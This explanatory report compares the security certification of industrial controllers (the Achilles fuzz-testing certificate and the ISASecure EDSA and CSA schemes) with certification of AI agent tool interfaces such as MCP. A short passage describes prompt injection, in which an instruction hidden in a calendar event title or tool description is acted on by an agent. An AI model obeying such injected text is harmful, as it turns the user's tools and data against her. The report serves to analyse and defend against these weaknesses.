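# Certifying AI agent interfaces: lessons from the security certification of industrial devices

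## What are industrial controllers and agent tool interfaces, and what does certifying them mean?

In security certification, an independent organisation checks a product against published requirements and issues a certificate if the product meets them. Manufacturers have obtained such certificates since 2007 for the computers that control factories, pipelines and power plants. Certificates for AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software, are much newer, and some are still proposals. The industrial programmes are a useful precedent for judging certificates for AI agents because they have run long enough for outsiders to compare the certificates with the devices.

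### Controllers and safety controllers

A controller is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machinery. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, describes the loop it works in. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to the controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor, carries out the command. For example, if a tank of liquid has to stay at 80 degrees and the thermometer reads 78, the controller opens the steam valve a little further and then checks the next reading. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process. Operators watch on a screen and can change the set point, but nobody approves each movement of the valve.

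The usual type of industrial controller is the programmable logic controller (PLC), which stores its instructions in memory that the plant's engineers can rewrite. The engineers write the control program on an engineering workstation, a computer running the manufacturer's software, and send it to the PLC over the plant's local network. The PLC receives and answers this traffic through its protocol stack, layered software that extracts commands from raw network packets. Some of the protocols are open, so anyone can read the specification. The engineering protocol, which the workstation uses to program, configure or update the controller, is often the manufacturer's own.

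*Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) lists engineering protocol commands that it calls potentially dangerous, including those for starting and stopping the PLC, loading new control logic, and replacing the firmware, the built-in software on which everything else runs. Engineers need these commands, but if the protocol has no authentication, or check on who is sending, anyone who can reach the controller over the network can use them too. Such a product is insecure by design, meaning that its intended functions lack basic protection and an attacker can misuse them without exploiting a programming error. Some controllers add a physical key switch as a safeguard, and NIST advises plants to leave it in the "Run" position except while someone is programming the device.

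A crash matters more in a plant than in an office. If the controller on the heated tank freezes, it stops adjusting the steam valve, and the tank may keep heating if the valve stays where it was. A frozen desktop computer can be restarted, but according to NIST, restarting a component is usually unacceptable in a running plant because the process depends on it continuously.

A false command can do harm even when every device works correctly. For example, a valve may open because its controller received a valid order to open it. NIST warns of incidents such as unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, which could damage equipment or endanger lives, and false readings that hide such changes from operators.

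Repairs are also slow. The manufacturer and the plant both have to test a software update, and the plant has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Controllers often stay in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, so a flaw that an evaluator misses can remain in a controller while the computers around it are replaced several times.

Many hazardous plants also have a safety controller, which shuts the plant down when conditions become dangerous. It typically has its own sensors and its own means of acting on the plant. On the tank, the safety controller might cut the steam when a separate thermometer reaches 110 degrees, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. Engineers traditionally kept safety controllers off the rest of the control network. Some modern designs let safety and ordinary controllers communicate, and a few manufacturers combine them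 in one device. If an attacker disables the safety controller, the plant may not shut down automatically the next time conditions become dangerous, though disabling it does not by itself cause an accident.

### How an agent calls a tool

A language model produces text and cannot open a calendar or delete a file by itself. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing and calling tools over many steps. It can do this only through a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions.

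*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop. The scaffold sends the model the user's task and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. If the reply is a request, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the model's context (the text the model works from at its next step) and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives its final answer or the scaffold stops it, for instance after too many calls. Any check on whether the model may make a particular call has to happen between the request and its execution, in the scaffold or in the tool.

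A tool interface consists of the description, inputs, outputs and permissions through which an agent uses an outside program or service. As South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, many tools are thin wrappers around existing services. The developer adds a description so that a model can find the service and work out how to call it.

The most widely used standard for such interfaces is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. Developers now download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines the protocol's three parts. The host is the application that the user runs, and it contains the scaffold. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents. A client is a component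 inside the host that connects it to exactly one server.

Take a harmless case. A user asks her assistant what meetings she has on Thursday, and the host already has a client for a calendar server. The messages then follow the pattern in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that deals with tool calls:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema (a formal statement of the permitted inputs) for each one. One tool is called "list_events", and its only input is a date.
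2. The host puts this information into the model's context along with the user's question. The model replies with a request to call "list_events" with Thursday's date.
3. The host checks the request against its permissions and may ask the user to confirm. The client then sends the call to the server.
4. The server checks that the date is valid and that this caller may read this calendar. It looks up the events and returns them as text: a budget review at ten, a dentist at two.
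5. The host adds that text to the context, and the model writes its answer to the user.

The server has handled a date and a calendar. It has not received the conversation, because the protocol is designed to keep the full history with the host.

Outside text entered the model's context at steps 2 and 5. The server's developer wrote the tool description. Anyone able to send the user an invitation could have written the event titles, and a title can contain an instruction. Prompt injection occurs when the agent wrongly treats such text as an instruction and acts on it. The Model Context Protocol specification addresses part of the problem. Clients must distrust a tool's annotations, the optional notes on how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. Servers "MUST" validate inputs, control access and sanitise outputs, but the specification only recommends, with a "SHOULD", that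 a human be able to refuse a tool call.

MCP itself does not enforce these duties. Bühler and colleagues observe that it defines messages and roles and leaves safety to the host and the developers. Many servers run as local programs with all the privileges of the agent that started them, so the calendar server on a user's laptop may be able to read her private files. The model adds further uncertainty. South describes agents as non-deterministic, meaning that the same task can lead to different calls on different occasions, so one successful trial is weak evidence about the next.

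### Why compare the two

An engineering protocol may give access to a steam valve, and a tool interface to a mailbox or a company database. In both cases, anyone who can get a command accepted can cause its effect. Both products are also hard for buyers to test themselves. Wetzels and colleagues had to record network traffic and reverse-engineer software to understand proprietary engineering protocols, and few plant owners have the staff to do that. A company choosing MCP servers faces a large and changing market (one directory listed over 6,000 when Bühler and colleagues wrote), and some of the servers run on machines the company will never see. Buyers in this position commonly rely on someone else's evaluation.

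### From requirement to certificate

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard that applies to products as different as kettles and software, defines the general vocabulary of certification. Certification starts with a requirement, a stated need such as "the controller refuses a new control program from an unauthenticated sender". Evaluators then gather evidence, for example by testing the product, inspecting it or auditing how its maker works. Reviewers decide whether the evidence shows that the product meets the requirement. If it does, the certification body, the independent organisation responsible for the evaluation, issues a certificate.

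Under the standard's definitions, only a third party with no stake as supplier or user can certify a product. A manufacturer that vouches for its own product makes a declaration. Another body may accredit the certification body, which means attesting that it is competent and impartial. After issuing a certificate, the certification body may repeat some checks periodically, which is called surveillance, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirements. A valid certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee.

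Every certificate also has a scope, which for a networked product should identify the exact version, components, protocols and settings that the evaluators covered. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) gives the example of a buyer who wants to know whether a coffee pot is electrically safe, when the standard covers only the cord and not the heating element. A pot that meets the standard can still shock its owner. Similarly, an industrial device's certificate can leave out the engineering protocol, and Wetzels and colleagues report that such omissions are not unusual.

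*What is certification?* (2021), a page from the former International Accreditation Forum, lists products, processes, systems and persons as things that can be certified. These are easy to confuse in security. A product certificate might cover one model of PLC with one version of its firmware. A certificate for a development process covers how the manufacturer designs, tests and repairs its products, so it is only indirect evidence about any one of them. ISASecure, an industrial programme, issues both kinds. An organisation can also have its management system certified, for example under ISO/IEC 27001, which deals with how it manages information security. A company with that certificate could still sell a controller with no password. Personnel certificates cover the competence of an individual engineer or auditor.

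### Four properties that evaluators can examine

Even when the object is a product and the scope is generous, "it passed" can refer to quite different properties.

Conformance means that an implementation follows a specification. Carleton (2026), who maintains the Model Context Protocol (MCP) at Anthropic, describes its conformance tests as tools for ensuring that software development kits implement the specification compatibly. *Conformance tests required for final SEPs*, a proposal that changed MCP's development process, requires a check or a documented exclusion for each new "MUST" and "SHOULD". Conformance helps products work together, but its value for security depends on what the specification requires. South recalls that MCP's initial design had no authentication, so a server could have conformed to it without checking who was calling.

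Robustness is the ability to keep working under bad input. Evaluators test it by fuzzing, which means sending a system many malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it fails. For industrial devices, communication robustness testing (CRT) combines fuzzing of the network protocols with heavy traffic, and the device passes if its essential functions continue. The Achilles programme based a certificate on this kind of test. A PLC that passes may still obey a well-formed "stop" command from an unauthorised sender, because that command is neither malformed nor unexpected.

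A functional security assessment is supposed to address that gap by checking that required security functions, such as authentication, are present. But a function can be present without being effective. Wetzels and colleagues describe how an assessor could mistakenly record that an interface has authentication because the engineering software prompts for a password. The check happens entirely in the software on the workstation, and the controller accepts commands from any program that skips it.

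Testing whether a product resists a skilled attacker requires someone to attack it, with time to study the product and freedom to go beyond a checklist. The result depends heavily on who tries and for how long, so this testing is harder to standardise than checking a list of functions. The IEC 62443 industrial security standards use security levels that run from 1, protection against accidental misuse, to 4, protection against well-resourced attackers. Wetzels and colleagues object that the levels are defined with vague phrases such as "moderate resources". They imagine a capable teenager with free analysis tools and a few spare weeks, able to break most proprietary extensions of a common industrial protocol, and find it unclear whether she counts as level 3 or level 4. The requirements are also cumulative. An authentication requirement that a product met at level 1 carries over when its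 maker applies for a higher level, and Wetzels and colleagues doubt that auditors re-examine it more strictly. A high level on a certificate therefore doesn't prove that anyone attacked the product with the skill and resources that the level describes.

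## What did the fuzz-testing certificates for industrial controllers measure?

The Achilles certificate, which the Canadian company Wurldtech introduced in 2007, measured only robustness, meaning whether a controller kept working under malformed messages and heavy traffic.

### Why controllers needed such a test

In 2007 many controllers failed when they received traffic that an office computer would ignore. Dale Peterson, a security consultant whose firm was a Wurldtech partner, wrote that year that the most common failure he saw was a controller that hung when it received a broadcast, a message addressed to every device on the local network, and had to be restarted. Controllers did not have to support broadcasts, but one that had no use for them should have discarded them and kept running. Many of Peterson's clients told him not to bother testing their controllers because they already knew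 the devices would fail.

Most manufacturers tested their protocol stacks, but mainly with valid messages, to confirm that the device did what the specification required. Peterson calls this positive testing. Negative testing uses messages that break the protocol's rules, such as a packet with a stated length of 200 bytes that contains only 20. The device should normally discard such a packet and keep working. If it mishandles the packet, an attacker may be able to crash or take control of the device, even if the plant has configured everything else carefully.

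Wurldtech's testers did this without knowing the device's internals, an approach called black-box testing. They connected to its network port, sent it traffic and watched what it did. They didn't need the source code, so they could run the same tests on any manufacturer's product. However, a black-box tester cannot see which parts of the software a test has reached.

### How a grammar generates tests

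The hard part of negative testing is choosing which faulty messages to send. In *Assessment and Testing of Industrial Devices Robustness Against Cyber Security Attacks* (2011), Tilaro and Copy describe a test bench they built at the physics laboratory CERN and note that the number of possible faulty messages grows exponentially with the number of fields in a message. Trying just eight values in each field of a ten-field message produces more than a billion combinations.

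Random input is a poor way to search such a large space. Tilaro and Copy explain that if a tester sends random strings to a web server, a simple parser will probably reject most of them immediately, and the code behind the parser goes untested. An expert can do better by guessing where programmers are likely to have made mistakes. Peterson gives the example of Lluis Mora of Neutralbit, who wrote 24 tests for OPC servers, which pass data between industrial programs. Mora found security flaws in a third of the servers he tested. But 24 tests cover very little of the protocol, and a different expert would have chosen different ones, so it is hard to base a certificate on them.

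Wurldtech generated its tests from a grammar, a formal description of a protocol's messages. For example, a grammar for Modbus, an open protocol for reading and setting values in a controller, defines a request as a header, a code for the function requested, and data. An attribute grammar also attaches information to each part, such as its correct length. *On Shaky Ground* (Byres, Hoffman and Kube, 2006) explains the technique using a tool called blackPeer. Kube worked at Wurldtech, and Peterson describes Achilles as using attribute grammars too.

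The process goes roughly like this, for a controller with 1,000 registers (storage cells for values, numbered here from 0 to 999):

1. The tester writes the grammar and records facts about the device, including how many registers it has.
2. The tester picks values to try in each field, mostly close to a limit. For the register number, these might be 0, 1, 999 and 1,000.
3. A program combines the values into test cases. One of them is a request to read two registers starting at number 999. Both figures are acceptable separately, but the second register does not exist.
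4. The program uses the recorded facts to work out the correct reply, in this case a particular error code, and stores it with the test.
5. A second program sends the messages in order and compares each reply with the stored one.

Step 4 makes the method practical at scale, since nobody could judge thousands of replies by hand. The grammar can also produce whole exchanges of messages. Earlier academic tools built only single packets, so they could not test behavior that depends on what the device has already received.

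Byres and colleagues ran about 5,000 Modbus tests on each of two major brands of controller. One controller failed about three-quarters of them and the other about a third. Most failures were incorrect error codes, which can do harm because the operator's screen translates them into messages about the plant. The worst fault was in the controller that failed fewer tests. It accepted a diagnostic command, intended only for serial cables, that made it stop replying. On a serial cable, a second command would have made it reply again. Over a computer network, the sender has to open a connection before sending a command, and the controller would not respond to the connection request, so it stayed offline until someone switched it off and on again. Byres and colleagues stress that nobody could have found this fault by examining Modbus or the network protocol alone.

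They ended by calling on standards bodies to mandate testing and certification. Wurldtech began certifying controllers in February 2007.

Peterson argued that a grammar was ideal for a certificate because its tests provably cover a defined portion of the possible malformed messages. That is an advantage over 24 hand-picked tests, but it doesn't establish how much of the device's code the tests exercised, or that they included the messages that would trigger the dangerous faults.

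### Level 1

The entry-level certificate, Level 1, covered six protocols that most networked equipment uses. Ethernet carries data across the local network, and ARP identifies which device on that network has a given address. IP carries packets between networks. ICMP handles error reports and "pings", short messages that check whether a device is responding. TCP and UDP deliver data to the right program on the device.

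An Ethernet frame contains an IP packet, which contains a TCP segment, which may contain a Modbus command or part of a web page. Level 1 tested the Ethernet, IP and TCP layers but not the Modbus commands or web pages they carried.

At launch, Level 1 had over 30 million tests, some of which used several packets, and a controller had to pass every one. A generator that combines field values can quickly produce millions of tests, so the number is less impressive than it looks. But the requirement to pass them all was strict, and Peterson thought a typical controller of the time would not have met it.

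Wurldtech also ran two common network scanners, Nessus and nmap, against each controller. IT staff had accidentally crashed controllers by scanning plant networks. Nessus can look for known vulnerabilities, but Wurldtech used the Level 1 scans only to check whether the controller kept operating while they ran.

### How the tester knew that the controller still worked

After receiving a bad packet, a controller may keep working normally, freeze, or run too slowly to be useful. A black-box tester has to tell these outcomes apart from outside the device. Wurldtech's *Achilles Certification Level 2 Requirements* (2012) describes how its testers did this for Level 2, the higher certificate.

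During the test, the controller runs a simple program that repeatedly switches one output on for half a second and off for half a second. The program also raises the voltage of another output in ten one-second steps and lowers it again in twenty. The Achilles equipment watches both outputs while it sends the test traffic. The pattern stops if the controller freezes, and the steps arrive late if the traffic takes up too much of the controller's time. The timing of each step may be off by 4 percent, or 40 milliseconds, and the voltage by 1 percent. In a plant, those outputs would move a valve or run a motor, so the test measures the controller's most important function.

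Four more monitors cover the network side. One checks that the network link stays up, another pings the device, and the other two check that its TCP and UDP ports still respond.

The conditions for passing depend on how fast the packets arrive. Every device has a rate above which it starts to discard traffic, either deliberately or because it cannot keep up. At or below that rate, all six monitors must show normal behaviour. Above it, the two outputs and the link must still be normal, but the ping and port monitors may show a warning. This is sensible because, during a flood of traffic, it matters more that a controller keeps running the machinery than that it answers quickly.

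However, the manufacturer specifies the rate, and may do so after the test if it did not know it beforehand. A manufacturer that specifies no rate must meet the stricter conditions at all speeds. Wurldtech could also grant exceptions for behaviour that the manufacturer had intentionally designed and documented, such as refusing new connections once a fixed number were open. The final certification report described these exceptions. Two controllers with the same certificate could therefore have tolerated quite different amounts of traffic, and a buyer who saw only the certificate's level would not know how much each had tolerated.

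Developers who ran the Level 1 tests on their own products also had to choose a packet rate. Keil's *Cyber Security*, a guide to network software for small Arm processors, advises them to lower the limit on packets per second if the test equipment reports an anomaly, and suggests starting at 2,000 for one modest chip. In Keil's set-up, a device fails the test when it leaves 10 percent of pings unanswered.

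None of the six monitors in Wurldtech's criteria checks whether the device replies correctly to a malformed message, although failing to do so was the fault Byres and colleagues found most often. The monitors also don't measure the device's internal state, so a controller could still pass if a malformed packet corrupted some memory without disturbing the outputs or the network ports. Tilaro and Copy wanted their own test bench to track memory use and processor load as well as output delays, and had to build the monitoring themselves because no existing tool could do this for industrial devices in general.

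### Level 2 and the control protocols

Level 2 included everything in Level 1. Siemens' *List of Achilles certified products* (2018) describes the additions as more tests, floods of traffic at higher rates and more conditions for passing. Peterson wrote in 2007 that Wurldtech also planned for Level 2 to cover the protocols engineers use to manage controllers, including those for web pages, file transfer and remote login, but neither Siemens' description nor Wurldtech's 2012 criteria mention these.

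Level 1 also excluded the protocols that carry commands to the machinery. Wurldtech tested them separately, and a controller that passed the Modbus tests was certified as "Level 1 + Modbus/TCP". At launch, Wurldtech offered two other additions, for DNP3, another open protocol, and Vnet/IP, a proprietary one. Peterson said the tests were separated for fairness, since different controllers use different control protocols and a single test could not compare them. He also called testing these protocols essential because they were much less likely than Ethernet or IP to have been thoroughly tested before.

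Buyers who gave Wurldtech early feedback worried that the plus sign would mislead people, because a controller with two additions was not necessarily better than a controller with one. The more serious risk was that buyers would settle for the basic certificate. Siemens' list suggests that manufacturers offered them the basic one. It includes dozens of controllers certified between 2012 and 2017, and every entry with a field for additional protocols has "N/A" in it.

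The same list shows how narrow each certificate was in other respects. One model in the S7-1500 series has five certification dates between May 2013 and April 2015, one for each of five successive firmware versions. Another product, an industrial PC, runs a software controller alongside Windows 7, and its certificate applies only to the controller.

### The first certificates and the programme since

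Wurldtech had grown out of research at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, and was about a year old when, as Control Engineering reported, it announced its first results. It held back the names of certified products until May 2007 so that no manufacturer would have the only one. The press release *Wurldtech Labs awards six controllers Achilles Certification* (2007) lists them:

- Yokogawa's CENTUM CS 3000 field control unit
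- Yokogawa's Vnet router for the same system
- Yokogawa's ProSafe-RS safety controller
- Emerson's DeltaV controller
- Invensys's Tricon safety controller, a model that attackers would target ten years later
- ICS Triplex's Trusted safety controller

Three of the six were safety controllers. Wurldtech published the Level 1 criteria at the same time. It planned to list the model and firmware version of every product that passed, and to report failures only to the manufacturer.

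The programme then spread to other laboratories. According to Wurldtech's *Achilles Communication Certification assesses the network robustness of industrial devices* (2012), the company accredited a laboratory inside Siemens in 2012 to perform the tests. This let a manufacturer of certified controllers do Achilles testing itself. ISASecure recognised Wurldtech's test equipment for the robustness part of its broader certificate.

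In May 2014, GE (2014) announced that it would buy Wurldtech, which gave the programme an owner that also sold industrial control equipment. The following year, GE's *Wurldtech Partners with DEKRA to Expand OT Security Certifications Worldwide* (2015) introduced the testing company DEKRA as the first independent firm licensed as a certification authority for Achilles. GE's software division, GE Digital, later took over the certificates and was issuing them by May 2017, when Control Design's *Bedrock SCC controller receives Achilles certification from GE Digital* (2017) reported that a new controller had passed at Level 2. In February 2018, GE (2018) gave the Japanese company NRI Secure the right to test devices and issue certificates independently. GE listed access to customers who required the certificate among the benefits for manufacturers.

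It is unclear whether anyone can still obtain an Achilles certificate. Keil's guide still describes GE Digital as offering the service, but GE has since split into three companies.

Achilles also had critics among its users. Tilaro and Copy tried it at CERN, then built their own test bench with Siemens, partly because Achilles supported too few protocols and gave them too little freedom to write new attacks. They followed ISASecure's published requirements for robustness testing, found that these did not cover industrial protocols, and wrote additional tests for them. The tests exposed critical faults in several devices' protocol stacks, which were reported to the manufacturers for repair. CERN's results support the basic method and suggest that the protocols outside the standard tests were worth testing.

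### What a pass showed

A controller with a Level 1 certificate had kept working through far more bad traffic than most controllers of 2007 could survive. The certificate was useful to plant owners because testing this themselves would have taken expensive equipment and weeks of work. It was good evidence that faulty network equipment or a careless scan would not stop the controller, if the owner ran the tested firmware with similar settings.

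Some manufacturers claimed more. An Emerson product manager told Control Engineering that controllers with the certificate had "demonstrated the robustness to survive network cyber attacks". Peterson was more careful, even though he was promoting the programme. He described a reliable protocol stack as a foundation and said that a secure controller also needed authentication, limits on what each user may do, correct configuration and physical protection, none of which Achilles tested.

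A pass was incomplete evidence even of how a controller handled malformed messages. Eric Byres, the first author of *On Shaky Ground*, gave an example in Tofino Security's *Honeywell Leads ICS and SCADA World with ISASecure Certifications* (2011), which recommended ISASecure's certificate over Achilles. The Siemens S7-1200, a small PLC, had a built-in web server. In 2011 it emerged that one bad packet could crash the web server, and that the crash then halted the PLC's main processor.

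Fuzz testing is good at finding this kind of fault, but Byres explained that Level 1 would have missed it because none of its tests sent malformed HTTP, the protocol of web pages. HTTP messages travel inside TCP envelopes, and Level 1 damaged only the envelopes. A controller could pass all 30 million tests and still fail on a single malformed web request. Siemens obtained Level 2 certificates for the S7-1200 with newer firmware in March 2014, but its list does not show whether the testers sent anything to the web server.

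A manufacturer could also turn off a weak protocol before submitting the controller. Peterson reported that Wurldtech was considering how to mark such cases, because "N/A" would not show whether the controller lacked a web server or had one that was disabled for the test. Many plant owners wanted Wurldtech to test every protocol the controller supported.

Byres's other examples are flaws that fuzz testing would not reveal. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, used a database password that Siemens had built into its software and that customers could not keep secret. RuggedCom, which makes network equipment for industrial sites, had also built passwords into its products. An intruder who knows such a password logs in with valid messages. The device accepts them, its outputs continue as normal, and the monitors in an Achilles test would not detect a problem. The monitors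 would also miss passwords sent across the network unencrypted, which Byres described as a problem with many PLCs at the time.

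## What did ISASecure add to fuzz testing, and what did it drop in 2019?

In 2010 ISASecure published the requirements for its first certificate, which combined a robustness test like that of Achilles with assessments of the device's security functions and of how the manufacturer developed the device. In 2019 the programme stopped requiring certification bodies to run the robustness test themselves and told them to audit the manufacturer's testing more closely instead.

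The ISA Security Compliance Institute, an industry consortium, runs the ISASecure programme. Its parent is the International Society of Automation, a professional society for automation engineers. The institute's first certificate, Embedded Device Security Assurance (EDSA), covered special-purpose computers that monitor or control an industrial process, such as PLCs, safety controllers and field sensors. The institute intended plant owners to require the certificate in their purchasing documents.

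One reason for the broader approach, Eric Byres wrote for Tofino Security, is that passing a robustness test does not show whether the software's engineers followed secure coding practices.

### The robustness test

The EDSA robustness test covered the same six protocols as Achilles Level 1, and laboratories at first used the Achilles equipment to run it. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Embedded Device Security Assurance* (2018), an overview of the scheme, states that the test aims to determine how far a device maintains its essential functions under adverse network traffic. Those functions include controlling the process, shutting it down safely, and letting operators see and adjust it.

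The detailed rules were in a specification numbered EDSA-310. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Guidance for transition to EDSA 2.0.0 and SSA 2.0.0* (2015) lists its requirements, which amount to roughly this procedure:

1. The manufacturer lists the device's essential functions and protocols. It also describes how the device should defend itself against heavy traffic, and states how much variation in the timing of its outputs is tolerable.
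2. The laboratory scans the device to find out which ports and protocols are open.
3. The laboratory sends malformed and unexpected messages in each of the six protocols and monitors the essential functions.
4. The laboratory sends heavy traffic, up to the rate of a flood, and monitors the same functions.

A device failed if its outputs showed too much jitter, or variation in timing. Suppose the controller on the heated tank adjusts the steam valve every 100 milliseconds, and its manufacturer has stated a tolerance of 10 milliseconds. If the test traffic makes the adjustments arrive 30 milliseconds late, the controller fails. Achilles had used a fixed tolerance for every device. Under EDSA the manufacturer stated the tolerance, and from 2015 it had to do so with at least 95 percent confidence. A pass therefore meant that the outputs had stayed within the manufacturer's own limit, which might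 be too loose for a particular plant.

The 2015 revision made the test harder in other ways. Heavy traffic now lasted two minutes instead of tens of seconds. If a flood interrupted an essential function, the function had to recover without help from an operator, a requirement that many controllers of 2007 would have failed. The institute also added new kinds of faulty message. For example, IP lets a sender split a packet into fragments, and the device now had to discard a packet whose fragments added up to more than the permitted length.

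Laboratories also had to check that alarms, historical records and communication with other controllers kept working adequately. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Recognition process for communication robustness testing tools* (2010) exempts test tools from monitoring such functions because the method differs too much between devices, so each laboratory had to devise its own. One of the 2010 requirements is titled "Submission of essential service opt-outs", which suggests that a manufacturer could exclude some functions from the test.

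A device did not have to answer a malformed message correctly. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *UDP Transport Protocol over IPv4 or IPv6 Robustness* rules out conformance as a goal, on the grounds that it can't be established just by watching a device's responses. Earlier versions had checked some aspects of conformance, but the institute removed those checks. As with Achilles, a controller could therefore pass while sending wrong error codes.

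Laboratories had to use a test tool that the institute had recognised. Before recognising a tool, the institute reviewed evidence from its maker that the tool could perform every required test, then asked for a few samples of recorded traffic, which it called a sanity check. The institute published each recognised tool's version number and a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that laboratories could confirm they had the same software. Devices from competing manufacturers therefore got much the same test, although a recognised tool could still miss faults.

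### Security functions

The second part of EDSA was the functional security assessment, in which the laboratory checked the device against a list of security features. One was role-based access, which gives users different permissions according to their jobs. An operator might be able to change the tank's set point but not load a new control program.

The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Functional Security Assessment* (2010) marks both role-based access and least-privilege access by default (giving users only the permissions they need) as ">1", apparently meaning that only devices above level 1 had to have them. If so, certification at level 1 did not guarantee that a controller limited what its users could do.

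The scheme also allowed other equipment to supply some of the required functions. For instance, a controller with weak access control might depend on a separate device that restricts who can reach it. This can be a sound design, and replacing every old controller is rarely practical, but the plant has the function only if it installs the other equipment and configures it properly. In 2018 the institute revised this rule to match the new IEC standard for components, which allows a device to meet some requirements as part of a larger system.

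### The development process

For the third part of EDSA, the laboratory examined how the manufacturer designed and tested its software. It reviewed the documented process and the artifacts, or records, that the process produced for the device. The institute's examples are a threat model, a list of security requirements, meeting minutes and internal test results. A threat model for the controller on the heated tank would describe who might want to tamper with the steam valve, how they could reach it, and what the designers did about it.

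One requirement limited how much risk could remain in a certified device from security problems the manufacturer already knew about. The limit depended on the certificate's level. A manufacturer could therefore get a certificate for a product with known flaws if the remaining risk was low enough.

These records are useful evidence, but their value depends on when the manufacturer wrote them. The institute acknowledges that a product may be older than its maker's secure development process, and that the maker may then create the records while adopting that process. A manufacturer that writes a threat model before designing the product can change the design to address the problems it finds, whereas fixing a problem found years later may mean replacing hardware or breaking compatibility with equipment in the field.

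### The scan for known vulnerabilities

In 2015 the institute added a fourth element, a scan for publicly known vulnerabilities. For example, if researchers had published a flaw in a particular version of a web server, the scan could detect that a device was running that version. Unlike in the Achilles scans, the findings counted towards the result.

The scan was an easy way to catch a common failing, shipping a product with old third-party software inside. It cannot find a flaw that nobody has published. Its result also goes out of date, because researchers keep finding new flaws in software that passed.

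### Levels, systems and standards

EDSA had three levels until October 2018, when the institute added a fourth to match the security levels of the IEC 62443 standards. Higher levels required more security functions and allowed less risk from known problems. The robustness test was the same at every level, so a level 3 controller did not have to withstand more malformed traffic than a level 1 controller.

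The institute also offers System Security Assurance (SSA), a certificate for whole control systems, which may combine controllers, operator stations and network equipment. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *SSA-100 Certification Scheme* describes it as a way to simplify purchasing for plant owners. To certify a system, laboratories searched its network for connected devices, scanned for known vulnerabilities, and tested how the system handled bad traffic and heavy traffic. Security Development Lifecycle Assurance (SDLA), which has no levels, certifies the process a manufacturer uses to develop its products.

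Each certificate corresponds to one or more parts of IEC 62443. Part 3-3 contains the security requirements for systems, part 4-1 for development processes, and part 4-2 for components. The table includes Component Security Assurance (CSA), which replaced EDSA in 2019.

| Certificate | What it covers | Parts of IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|
| EDSA | Embedded devices | 4-1 from February 2018, 4-2 from October 2018 |
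| CSA | Embedded devices, software applications, general-purpose computers and network devices | 4-1 and 4-2 |
| SSA | Control systems | 3-3, later also 4-1 |
| SDLA | Development processes | 4-1 |

According to ISA's guide to the programme, a CSA or SSA product certificate means both that the product meets the technical requirements and that its maker developed it under an SDLA-certified process.

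Most of the certificates came before the standards. Parts 4-1 and 4-2 did not appear until 2018, eight years after the first EDSA requirements. According to the ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Policy for transition to CSA 1.0.0 and SSA 4.0.0* (2019), EDSA version 2.0.0 was aligned with neither of them. Yet ISASecure's *Component Security Assurance (CSA) Certification*, the programme's web page for buyers and manufacturers, describes that version as designed for certifying products to both. A buyer who needs a product that meets IEC 62443 should therefore check which version of EDSA is on the certificate.

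### What changed in August 2019

CSA took effect on 28 August 2019. It extended certification to the software, computers and network equipment around controllers, which EDSA had not covered. It also dropped the robustness test run by the certification body, as did SSA. The institute instead required a "deeper and broader" technical audit of how manufacturers do their own robustness testing.

Ristaino, the institute's managing director, gave the reasons for dropping the laboratory tests in *Securing the Supply Chain* (May 2019). The commercial test tools did not cover every protocol, so laboratories were already auditing the manufacturer's records for the rest, and each assessment mixed testing with auditing. Manufacturers were also running the same tests during development, so he considered the laboratory's tests redundant. Dropping them would cut the laboratory's work and cost by about 20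 percent. He presented the change as part of a broader effort to make certification cheaper. The institute lowered its own fees at the same time, from at least $7,500 for a first certificate to $1,200 a year.

The argument about protocols is strong. EDSA's six protocols did not include HTTP, so its test too would have missed the web server bug in the Siemens S7-1200. The laboratory's independent test also left out industrial protocols such as Modbus, which carry commands to the machinery. For the web server and these protocols, a buyer under EDSA already depended on the manufacturer to test properly and on the laboratory to check the records.

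A manufacturer can also test in ways that an outside laboratory usually cannot. It has the source code, so it can see which parts of the software a test reaches. It can repeat the tests on every release, while a laboratory typically examines one. Its engineers can repair faults found during development before any plant installs the product. An audit that pushes manufacturers to test well could improve all their products, including those they never submit for certification.

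Under CSA, a buyer no longer gets an independent observation of the device. The laboratory reviews tests that the manufacturer designed, ran and interpreted, whereas under EDSA someone outside the company sent the traffic and watched the outputs. The manufacturer's engineers may have sent the traffic too slowly to cause trouble, monitored the network port but not the outputs, or dismissed an intermittent crash as a problem with the test equipment. A good auditor will ask about all of this, but can only work from the records and the engineers' answers.

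The change also means that two certified controllers may have been through quite different tests. Every EDSA laboratory used a recognised tool to run the same published list of tests, but manufacturers can now choose their own tools and methods.

If laboratories almost never failed a device that its manufacturer had already tested, their tests were largely redundant and the institute gave up very little by dropping them. If they regularly failed such devices, the tests were worth more than the 20 percent they cost. Ristaino doesn't report how often this happened. Even a low failure rate would be hard to interpret, because manufacturers have more reason to test carefully when they expect an outside test.

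Under CSA, an independent laboratory still assesses the product's security functions and scans it for known vulnerabilities, and it may do additional testing. But CSA does not require the laboratory to search for unknown flaws by attacking or fuzzing the product itself.

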